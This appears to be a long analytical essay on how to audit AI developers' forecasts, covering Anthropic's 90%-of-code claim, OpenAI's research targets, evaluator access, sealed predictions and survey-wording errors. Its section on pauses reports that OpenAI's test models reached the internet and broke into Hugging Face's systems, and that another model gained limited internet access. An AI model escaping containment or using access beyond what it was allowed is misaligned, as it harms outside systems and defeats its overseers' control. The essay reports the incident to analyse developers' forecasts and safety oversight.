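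The strongest evidence for 90% comes from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the company told regulators that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, 18 months after the forecast and about a year after the deadline. The share may have passed 90% earlier, since the filing gives a figure only for September.

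| Whose code, and which code | Share near the deadline | Earliest good evidence of 90% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | Roughly 20% to 40% in most businesses | None so far | Nearly 15 months and still counting |
| Some teams at Anthropic | About 90% | October 2025 | Five weeks at most |
| Everything useful written at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | October 2025, if Amodei was counting this way | Possibly none |
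| Contributions to Anthropic's codebase | About 50% of merged lines | September 2026 | One to 12 months |
| Code that Anthropic kept without human changes | Unknown | None | Unknown |

Amodei's answer was about employment, so listeners would most naturally have taken "the code" to mean code in general. On that reading, the forecast was badly wrong. On the more generous reading that he meant Anthropic's codebase, the forecast was right about the direction, but its date was up to a year too early. It came true at about the time he gave only on the loosest readings. A forecaster can't fairly choose one of those after the deadline, and Amodei was doing roughly that when he called the forecast "absolutely true".

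Critics of Amodei's forecast should still compare it with a forecast of no change. Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. If we take that as 3%, a no-change forecast was 47 points below the October 2025 share of 50%, while Amodei's 90% was 40 points above it. On the logit scale, the errors are 3.5 and 2.2. Amodei's forecast was therefore closer for Anthropic's merged code, though most people remember it as hype. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had marked his calendar to revisit the forecast after twelve months, hoping to laugh at it. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), he instead concluded that Amodei wasn't exactly right, but had gone wrong mainly by being too facile.

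Amodei gave no probability, so to score his forecast, Redwood took the middle of his range, 4.5 months, as his median and inferred that he saw about a 65% chance of the share reaching 90% within six months. If the share didn't reach 90% in that time, the 65% estimate gets a Brier score of 0.42 and a logarithmic score of 1.5. Redwood expected the share to reach 90%, on a reasonable definition, after 9 to 15 months. That range was much closer than Amodei's and may turn out to be right.

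### What a 90% share means

Infobae points out that the filing doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes. If Claude makes nine changes of 10 lines each and a person makes one of 900 lines, Claude has written 90% of the changes but about 9% of the lines. The filing also doesn't give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human edits.

Anthropic's figures for total output raise a similar question. In June, it reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the next quarter, the filing put the average amount of code contributed per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Output may have risen more than fivefold in three months. But a few people running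 many agents can raise an average without changing what a typical engineer does, and "contributed" may cover more than "merged". If it does, the 80% in May and the 90% in September measure different things, and an auditor can't treat them as points on the same trend.

A high share also doesn't mean that AI has replaced the code people used to write. Suppose engineers keep writing as much by hand as before, and Claude adds enough to make the total k times as large. Claude's share is then

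1 − 1/k

If engineers write as much code as before and the total volume grows to eight times what it was, AI's share of the code is 87.5%. At ten times, it is 90%. Amodei used the same relationship in reverse when he told Benioff that engineers could end up ten times more productive if Claude wrote 90% of the code. That is correct only if Claude's lines are worth as much as an engineer's.

Claude's lines of code may be worth much less than ordinary code. METR (2026) notes that AI can speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, but that such code may have only 5% to 20% of the value of ordinary code. If all of Claude's code were like that, 90% of the lines would account for 31% to 64% of the value. This is an extreme case, since many Anthropic staff thought by mid-2026 that Claude's code was about as good as theirs. METR estimated that Anthropic's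 researchers were working about 2.3 to 2.9 times as fast, far below tenfold, and gave several reasons why these estimates could be too high. Redwood had guessed less than twofold for a company where AI writes 90% of the code.

### OpenAI's two targets

OpenAI announced its target of building an AI research intern in October 2025. *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reported that the company was on track for an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

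That definition doesn't include a required success rate. OpenAI has probably met the target if "can" means that the system sometimes finishes such a task, but the company's own figures make this doubtful if it means that the system usually does. Even in October, agents succeeded at only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and tasks lasting a few days are presumably harder. People had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't count against the target, but it means that the 35% doesn't measure what the agents can do alone.

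OpenAI also reported that its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This shows that researchers rely heavily on agents, but it doesn't measure what the agents achieved, because an agent that runs all day and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. An outside auditor could accept that OpenAI met the target by its own definition, but would want to see a version of that definition from before September 2026 and a sample of the multi-day tasks.

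The older target isn't due until July 2027. OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in 2023 to work out how to make AI systems far more capable than people do what people intend, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, but other staff could have continued working toward the target. By OpenAI's own account, a central part of the problem was still unsolved ten months before the deadline. In the same September report that announced the research intern, OpenAI wrote that it didn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", and that it couldn't assume progress in alignment and safety would keep pace with capabilities. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI that designs and builds its own successors.

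Two targets, one met on time and the other far behind, are too few to show that developers predict progress in capabilities better than progress in safety. The comparison still matters for planning, because in 2023 OpenAI wanted to finish the alignment work before superintelligence arrived, and it now aims to have the automated researcher by March 2028.

### Successes and forecasts that were too cautious

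Anthropic's conditional forecast from June 2026 has come true. The company said that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months, and that if this continued, AI could complete tasks lasting days in 2026. In November METR reported a 50% time horizon of 27 hours, or more than three eight-hour working days. Since the predicted event happened, the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the trend held exactly.

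The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that Anthropic's projected operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 was $559 million. The actual profit was $974 million, 74% higher. Because a company's profit depends partly on its own spending decisions, this error is weak evidence about how well Anthropic foresees AI progress.

Amodei has also claimed earlier successes. In the March 2025 interview, he said that in 2019 he and his colleagues expected AI models to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. Both happened. To count this as a successful forecast, an auditor would need something they wrote in 2019, along with whatever else they predicted that year. In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, plus or minus "a year or two". If forecasts can be off by that much, the code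 forecast would count as correct under every interpretation that has a known date.

### Do six-month claims take six to 18 months?

Todd suggests a simple correction for company leaders' optimism: if they say something will happen in six months, expect it in six to 18. The rule implies that events take between one and three times as long as leaders say. These are the statements about capability or adoption for which both times are roughly known, with the all-code reading added because it is still unresolved:

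| Statement | Stated time | Actual time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code contributions | Up to 6 months | Up to 18 months | Up to 3.0 |
| AI as good as a mid-level engineer | About 12 months | About 16 months | 1.3 |
| Automated research intern | 11 months | 10 months | 0.9 |
| AI completes tasks lasting days | 7 months | 5 months | 0.7 |
| AI writes 90% of all code | Up to 6 months | Nearly 21 months so far | At least 3.4 |

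The first four forecasts are consistent with the idea that leaders' claims come true within three times the stated period, though two came slightly early. But only the code forecast was a six-month claim, and whether it falls within Todd's range depends on how it is read. Three of the four also depend on the developers' own data. Even if the four were a random sample, a rule that held only 47% of the time would pass all four tests about once in 20 tries (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

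Leaving out events that haven't happened makes the rule look even better. Musk's forecast has no ratio because AI still isn't smarter than every human at everything, and the ratio can't be calculated until a forecast comes true. Averaging only the completed cases will therefore underestimate the typical delay. The sample supports Todd's broad point that several claims that sounded like hype came true within a year or so of their predicted dates, but it is too small and selective to support the numbers six and 18.

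The rule is also ambiguous for longer forecasts, where it matters most. Redwood Research records that in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, among other abilities. In his interview that month, Amodei gave a longer period for something similar, two to four years, with 70% to 80% confidence. The company's forecast can be read as January 2027, 22 months after it was made. If leaders tend to be up to a year late, powerful AI should arrive by January 2028. If events take up to three times as long as leaders say, it could arrive as late as September 2030. We can't use a six-month claim to tell which version of the rule is right, because both give 18 months.

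## Why developers' forecasts are hard to audit

AI developers can influence the outcomes they forecast. When Anthropic predicts powerful AI by early 2027, its own staff help decide whether that happens by choosing how much computing power to use, when to release a model and which results to publish. The US Energy Information Administration, by contrast, can't build power stations to make its projections come true. An auditor can still check a developer's forecast, but it may prove right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with foresight.

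### When the forecaster can change the outcome

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then halted several kinds of work, including some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The first three rows of this table come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The last row comes from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

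| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet | Until it had cleared each job; many were still paused on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| The largest reinforcement-learning run it had planned | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Training and testing of its most capable models, after one gained limited internet access on 20 September | 11 days |

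Suppose an OpenAI researcher predicted in June that a training run of a certain size would produce a model scoring 60% on Test Q, an invented benchmark, by the end of September. Pauses delay the end of the run until November, and the model scores 61%. The researcher got the date wrong but was right about what that much training would achieve. An auditor can show this only if the researcher also recorded the conditional claim that a run of this size would score about 60%. The auditor then gives that claim its own row.

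The pauses don't excuse the missed date, because an unconditional forecast should allow for the chance of a pause. OpenAI's staff were better placed than anyone to estimate that chance. An auditor also can't just subtract 25 days (two weeks plus 11 days) from a late result, because the two pauses covered different work and the largest run waited longer. OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it covers. If the total computing power for that use is fixed, the work itself gets 1/1.2, or 83%, of what it had before. OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delays to its research but gave no total.

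The slowdown was partly due to the models' own progress. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. If someone had predicted both that level of ability and a prompt release, the ability itself could have made the release forecast wrong. An auditor would then be mistaken to treat the delay as evidence of slow progress.

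A developer can also make a poor forecast come true by changing its own plans. A company that has promised a certain score by December can move staff and chips onto that test in October. To detect this, an auditor needs the company's planned budget from the time of the forecast and a log of pauses, with the reasons written down when they began. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training for its new models by six weeks, and that the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident. Without such a log, outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of the reason.

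### Tests that developers fund and data that only they hold

OpenAI announced o3's record score on the FrontierMath test in December 2024. The same day, according to Sarma and colleagues, it came out that the company had funded the test's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't been told. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained its model on the problems, but it gives an auditor a reason to want the result repeated on problems the company has never seen.

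A developer can also choose which version of a model is tested. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in LM Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The public version was substantially different. A forecast that Llama 4 would rank near the top could therefore have come true because of a model the public couldn't use. Sarma and colleagues add that developers often use nonstandard prompts, and that outside testers often get substantially lower scores. A forecast should therefore specify both the test and who will run it.

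InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify some results, including OpenAI's perplexity figures. The records that would best show how much AI is speeding up AI research, such as logs of code changes, also belong to AI companies.

Public data can also be months behind. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate on the company's index was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released, Infobae reports. Three of those models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are compatible. The public-data estimate was useful here, but it would have been less useful if the unreleased models had made a larger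 jump.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share such data with regulators or evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. But they expect individual companies to hold back, since the first to publish would expose itself to competitors and regulators. If the companies agreed to measure the same things in the same way, this would be less of a problem.

### Changing the milestone or the release date

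In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and one of its managers called the arrangement "deep access". The founder of an AI safety group told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such arrangements yet and that it expects to deepen them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

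OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still keep the promise. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the announcement referred to commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's September promise. The programme may well satisfy the accord, but an auditor has to grade the promise by its original wording. That would be easier if Altman had listed conditions anyone could check, such as whether evaluators may speak to any employee without permission.

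Developers also decide when a model becomes public, and so when a forecast about public models comes true. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models to selected partners first. OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Test Q forecast was about "a publicly available AI system", and it is unclear from that wording whether a model that fifty partner companies can use would count. A company could even bring a release forward by a week to meet a forecast's deadline. Auditors should therefore ask when a model first reached the score inside the company and when the public could first use it.

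### Companies that grade themselves

Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover, among other things, how far its models can automate AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

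The public version of the next report, in August, said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

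An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a trivial difference beside the uncertainty in any such estimate. "Not yet 2" and "roughly 2" are both defensible descriptions of it, but they give readers different impressions, and METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative. The wording matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

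None of this shows bad faith, and METR could make the comparison only because Anthropic gave it the private report. But a company that assesses its own results near a threshold can round towards the answer it prefers without writing anything false. It would be better for the company to publish the estimate, its range and the probability that the threshold has been crossed, and for somebody else to judge whether it has.

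### Incentives in both directions

Developers have conflicting incentives, so an auditor can't assume that they always exaggerate and correct for it. Investors and potential recruits reward ambition, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for stock-market listings in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. An alarming forecast may lead regulators to impose new rules and may turn the public against the company, but it can also help the developer by making its products seem important.

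Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its work vary widely. In informal polls, staff using its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's public report in August put the speedup of its research below two. Both figures can be honest, since they come from different months and a person who works faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. A developer with two such figures could still quote the higher one when raising money and the lower one when reassuring a regulator.

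An auditor can check whether a company adjusts its forecasts to suit its audience by comparing what it told investors, officials and the public in the same month. For example, in March 2025, Anthropic gave the US government an earlier date for powerful AI than the one its chief executive mostly gave in an interview. The two descriptions of powerful AI differed somewhat, so the gap doesn't show that anyone tailored the date. A consistent pattern over several years would be stronger evidence.

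### How forecasts change what they predict

Sarma and colleagues use the term reflexivity for the way forecasts influence the events they describe. Forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. This influence can be useful, as it was when chip companies planned around Moore's Law.

Warnings can make the forecasts behind them wrong. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If they do slow down, the forecasts of rapid progress that worried them will turn out too fast.

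A small invented example shows what this does to calibration. Suppose a harmful event has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. A published probability of p makes people take precautions, which lower the chance to

0.6 − 0.5p

Suppose a harmful event has a 60% chance of happening if a forecaster publishes nothing, and publishing a forecast of p lowers that chance by 0.5p because people react to it. If she publishes 60%, the real chance falls to 30%. If she does this for many similar events, she will look badly overconfident, although her analysis was right each time. To be well calibrated, she has to publish a number that is still correct after people have reacted, and solving p = 0.6 − 0.5p gives 40%. But the event is then more likely than if she had published 60% (40% instead of 30%), so a forecaster who wants to prevent harm should publish a different number from one who wants a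 good score.

Saffron Huang goes further in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a response to *AI 2027*. She argues that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", and she objects to the emphasis on accuracy and credentials in *AI 2027*, which she thinks gives people a misleading picture of the near future. Her argument is a good reason for forecasters to say which decisions could change the outcome, but a weaker reason to stop checking forecasts, because a wrong forecast does more damage when it is influential.

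An auditor can't observe what would have happened if a forecast had never appeared. They can check whether the people who made the relevant decisions cited it, and compare public forecasts with secret ones, which can't have influenced anyone but the forecasters themselves. Outside forecasters aren't a fully independent check. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes.

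### Why developers' forecasts are still worth having

Developers know things that other forecasters have to guess. OpenAI had this kind of knowledge when it predicted GPT-4's loss. A company that has already bought its chips and scheduled a training run can also say more about next year than someone extrapolating from public data. Its forecast may reveal little about its foresight, but a government that wants to prepare for the next model still needs the information.

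There is some evidence that insiders have been more accurate about how much AI speeds up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, and METR later estimated about 2. Compared with METR's estimate, the top of Greenblatt's range was 0.62 doublings too low and Anthropic's minimum was 0.42 too low.

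Comparing Greenblatt with Anthropic is unfair because he was forecasting, while Anthropic was estimating something already under way, using data he didn't have. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 also includes the top of his. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were slightly too optimistic and most other groups too cautious, but it covers a period of fast AI progress, when optimists were bound to do well. A fairer test would be to ask company staff and outside forecasters the same questions on the same day, and to repeat this over several years.

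Until somebody does that, it makes sense to ask developers mainly about things they can see directly, such as the size of their next training run or their unreleased models' scores. Outsiders can then use those answers in their own forecasts of how AI will affect research or employment.

### What securities law and the EU's code require

American law gives companies some reason to be careful about what they tell investors. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. The protection generally applies if the company labelled the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that whoever made it knew it was false. The protection doesn't cover an initial public offering, in which a company first sells shares to the public, but courts have developed a similar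 defence that gives these companies some protection if their forecasts come with specific warnings.

Securities rules prohibit misleading investors, but a sincere forecast can be badly wrong without breaking them. They don't require a company to give probabilities or to grade its forecasts later. The most helpful principle for an auditor comes from *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court case. The court held that an honest opinion in an offering document can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. This encourages companies to explain the basis of their forecasts, but it also gives them a reason to include very few.

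Anthropic's filing of October 2026 shows that legal risk doesn't guarantee precise wording. It states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This claim is about the past, so the special protection for forecasts doesn't cover it. Because a false statement in such a filing can carry legal risk, the figure is more credible than a remark in an interview. But the filing doesn't define "contribution", so even an investor who trusts the number can't tell exactly what it measures.

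The European Union comes closer to asking for an auditable forecast. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories that develop the most capable models have to divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

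A developer's estimate of when its models will reach a risk tier would supply most of what a forecast audit needs, but each company defines its own tiers and judges when a model has passed one. The company must give its full framework to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary, and the EU's code of practice doesn't require anyone to score the estimates afterwards. Definitions can also differ within a company. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU's requirements, OpenAI explains that its older safety policy may define catastrophic risk differently, so a forecast written under one document can't safely be graded under the other. The AI Office could solve several of these problems by keeping every version of each framework and publishing the estimates once their dates have passed.

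### Sealed predictions

A company that won't publish a forecast because doing so would reveal its plans can seal it instead. The company writes the forecast down, adds a long random string, and runs the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. It publishes only the code. When the forecast falls due, it releases the text and the random string, and anyone can run the function again to confirm that the code matches. Changing even one digit of the forecast would produce a different code. Without the random string, outsiders could uncover a forecast that was just a whole-number percentage by trying all 101 possibilities.

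A seal proves that a company made a forecast by a certain date, but not how many others it made. Suppose a company seals ten forecasts separately, each with a 20% chance of coming true, and later opens only a successful one. If the forecasts are independent, the chance that at least one will come true is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The company should therefore put all its forecasts in one numbered list under a single seal and name the opening date in advance. An auditor should report any list not opened by then as a failure to disclose.

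Sealing a forecast also limits its influence on the outcome, because investors and rivals can't react to a forecast they haven't seen. Staff still know what they predicted, though, and can work to make it come true. Secrecy also makes a sealed forecast a poor warning, so a company that expects its next model to be dangerous should tell the relevant authorities straight away, even if it keeps the details from competitors.

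### Outside resolvers and evaluators with internal access

An outside resolver decides whether a forecast came true, under rules agreed before anyone knows the outcome. This prevents developers from interpreting unclear results the way they prefer, but a resolver who has only the company's numbers can check little more than the arithmetic. For many of the most important forecasts, the resolver needs access to the company's internal information.

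METR's work at Anthropic, which lasted about 11 weeks, is the most relevant example. METR saw results for unreleased models and interviewed staff, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

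METR is largely but not completely independent of the companies whose models it evaluates. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But the companies give METR the access to their models and free use of them that it needs for its research. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could refuse to work with the evaluator again, unless a law or a long contract prevented it.

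Contracts can address some of these problems. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations working with OpenAI, describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and related statements. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

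Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can still choose which staff Apollo may speak to. This seriously weakens an investigation into unknown problems, because OpenAI may not choose the employee who knows about a problem. The restriction matters less for grading a forecast. If a company has predicted a score of 80% on a named test, an evaluator needs the right model and the ability to run the test, but doesn't have to interview everyone.

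The current arrangements at OpenAI are meant to address safety, not to grade forecasts. But METR has already seen Anthropic's internal forecasts of its future models' performance on various measures. With Anthropic's agreement, METR could keep a dated copy, wait for the models to finish training and publish only a score, such as "eight of ten results fell inside the 80% ranges". This would reveal almost nothing about Anthropic's methods. Before either side knew the score, Anthropic would have to give up the right to redact it.

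## What a published audit should report

If METR announced only that eight of ten results at Anthropic fell inside the company's forecast ranges, readers couldn't tell whether there had originally been fifteen forecasts and five had been dropped, or how METR had graded an ambiguous result. Most audits involve much less secrecy, so auditors can publish enough for a stranger to repeat them. Repeating an audit requires a record of each forecast, which is mainly the forecaster's job, and a record of the grading, which is the auditor's.

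### What to record about the forecast

Costa lists six things that any dated AI forecast should report:

1. **Target:** the exact quantity, and which systems it covers.
2. **Test:** the benchmark and its version, how its questions have changed, and how to convert scores between versions.
3. **System and budget:** the model, the software and tools around it, the judge, and the computing budget for answering.
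4. **Joint observations:** the systems on which somebody has measured both the predictor and the outcome, and what the forecaster assumes about the rest.
5. **Provenance:** where the data came from, whether the sources depend on one another, and whether anyone has repeated the results.
6. **Backtest:** a frozen plan for testing the method on past data, with a proper scoring rule or a count of how often its ranges contain the outcome.

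Anyone who predicts time horizons from training compute should report, under joint observations, that companies mostly hide the compute of their strongest models, so the missing values are not random.

A backtest plan is frozen if the forecaster fixes the data, the cut-off dates and the scoring rule before running the backtest. Otherwise the forecaster can keep adjusting the method until it looks good. Later information can still leak into a backtest with a frozen plan, in the ways that Paleka and colleagues describe, so the forecaster should also state in the plan how they will prevent leaks.

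Costa designed his list for forecasts that extend a measured trend. A forecaster who relies on general judgement can write "none" under joint observations and backtest, which is useful for readers to know. The list also doesn't explicitly include the probability, the conditions or the date of each revision, and an auditor needs all three.

### What to record about the grading

| Item | What the auditor publishes |
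|---|---|
| Sampling rule | Where the auditor searched, for which dates, and what counted as a forecast |
| Archived wording | The full passage, its date and a saved copy |
| Resolution criteria | The rule behind each verdict, and when the auditor fixed it |
| Graders | Who they are, who graded what, and any job, money or friendship linking them to the forecasters |
| Baseline | The rival forecast, and when the auditor chose it |
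| Exclusions | Every forecast left out, with the reason |
| Uncertainty about outcomes | An error range, or the figures from each conflicting source |
| Disputed choices | The overall result under each reasonable alternative |
| Correction log | What changed, when, why and at whose request |

An audit should list the forecasts it excluded so that readers can add them back in. The August 2026 grading of *AI 2027* dropped some older predictions, and readers would need such a list to work out how much this changed the result.

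If an auditor could reasonably have decided three questions either way, those choices combine into 2³ = 8 possible overall results. The auditor should name a main result and print the lowest and highest of the eight beside it.

An audit should disclose any links between its graders and the forecasters. A link doesn't disqualify a grader, since people who know enough to grade AI forecasts often know the people who made them. Costa states in one sentence that he had no outside funding and no financial interest in the organisations he discusses. If an AI model did some of the grading, the auditor should name the model and publish its instructions. Readers may want to know, for example, that Claude graded a forecast by Anthropic.

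### What carries over from epidemic forecasting

Medical researchers have hundreds of reporting checklists, but they had none for epidemic forecasts until Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) published the 19-item EPIFORGE checklist in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. They drafted 20 items and asked a panel of 46 modellers and users of forecasts to rate the importance of each from 1 to 10. They kept items with an average rating of at least 8 and dropped those below 5. The group discussed the rest at a meeting.

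Several items apply to AI forecasts almost unchanged. Researchers should say whether they made a forecast before or after the outcome, justify how far ahead it looks, and compare it with a simpler method. They should give each published version a date and a permanent identifier, to prove that the forecast came before the outcome and show when it changed. They should also share their data and code or explain why they can't. AI companies with good reasons for secrecy could still follow this rule by explaining those reasons.

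Other items need adapting for AI. EPIFORGE includes an item on whether a forecast for one epidemic would hold in other populations. The nearest question for AI is whether a forecast about software tests is any guide to office work. Pollett and colleagues also accept that a new disease may have no existing rival forecast to compare against. A new AI benchmark has the same problem, but an auditor can at least compare against a forecast of no change.

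EPIFORGE is meant for researchers reporting their own forecasts, so none of its 19 items covers how to choose other people's forecasts, who should grade them or what to do about a disputed outcome. An audit of AI forecasts needs other guidance on these points.

Publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that people follow it, and basic omissions are common. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, a review of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that only 3 of 19 forecasting studies explicitly reported testing their model on a later period than the one they had fitted it to. Some of those studies may be older than EPIFORGE, so this result isn't a fair test of the checklist.

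An audit should report each checklist item separately, because a single grade can hide a serious fault. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of the risk from mosquito-borne viruses, converted the EPIFORGE checklist into nine criteria worth 0 to 2 points each and rated any study with more than 15 points "very high". A study could therefore get zero on one criterion and still earn the top rating with 16 points. An AI audit graded this way could earn the top rating without listing its exclusions, an omission that could invalidate its result.

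### Why the exact question has to be published

A survey of the expert panel LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for the world. LEAP's first report, in late 2025, instead stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. A footnote described a third question, about the probability of the panel's choice.

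The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that one person can honestly give different answers to these questions. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that "rapid" comes first is then

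0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

Suppose that, on the question LEAP actually asked, she expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. If her score depends on the squared error, her best answer is the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 panelists, or 37%. If it depends on the absolute error, her best answer is the more likely number, 13 panelists, or 23%. (titotal gives 35% and 20%, but the example's numbers give 37% and 23%.) A survey therefore has to publish its scoring rule as well as its question.

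The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and the instructions weren't repeated at the end. One superforecaster later said he had misread it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, responded well and corrected three passages. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". That description is accurate, but nobody knows how many panelists understood the question that way when they answered it.

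The institute had a good reason for asking about a vote. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panelists' choices and score the forecasts. titotal suggests asking people directly how likely they think each scenario is, then adding a question about the vote. That seems the best solution, because the first question shows what people believe about AI and the second tests how well they predict the panel.

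*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* printed its questions in full in an appendix, which allowed an outside reader, Yarrow Bouchard, to find the mistake. The full text also allowed Bouchard to object that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, which may have led people to expect more progress than they otherwise would have.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey of economists improved the question by asking how likely each scenario was to be an expert panel's most common choice, and by reminding people to allow for disagreement among the experts. But the public summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, again doesn't mention the panel. It reports that economists gave a 47% probability that the moderate scenario "would most closely match the world in 2030". The survey also showed respondents the average answers from LEAP, which could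 have pulled their own answers towards those figures. An auditor therefore needs to know what information respondents were shown, in addition to the wording of the question.

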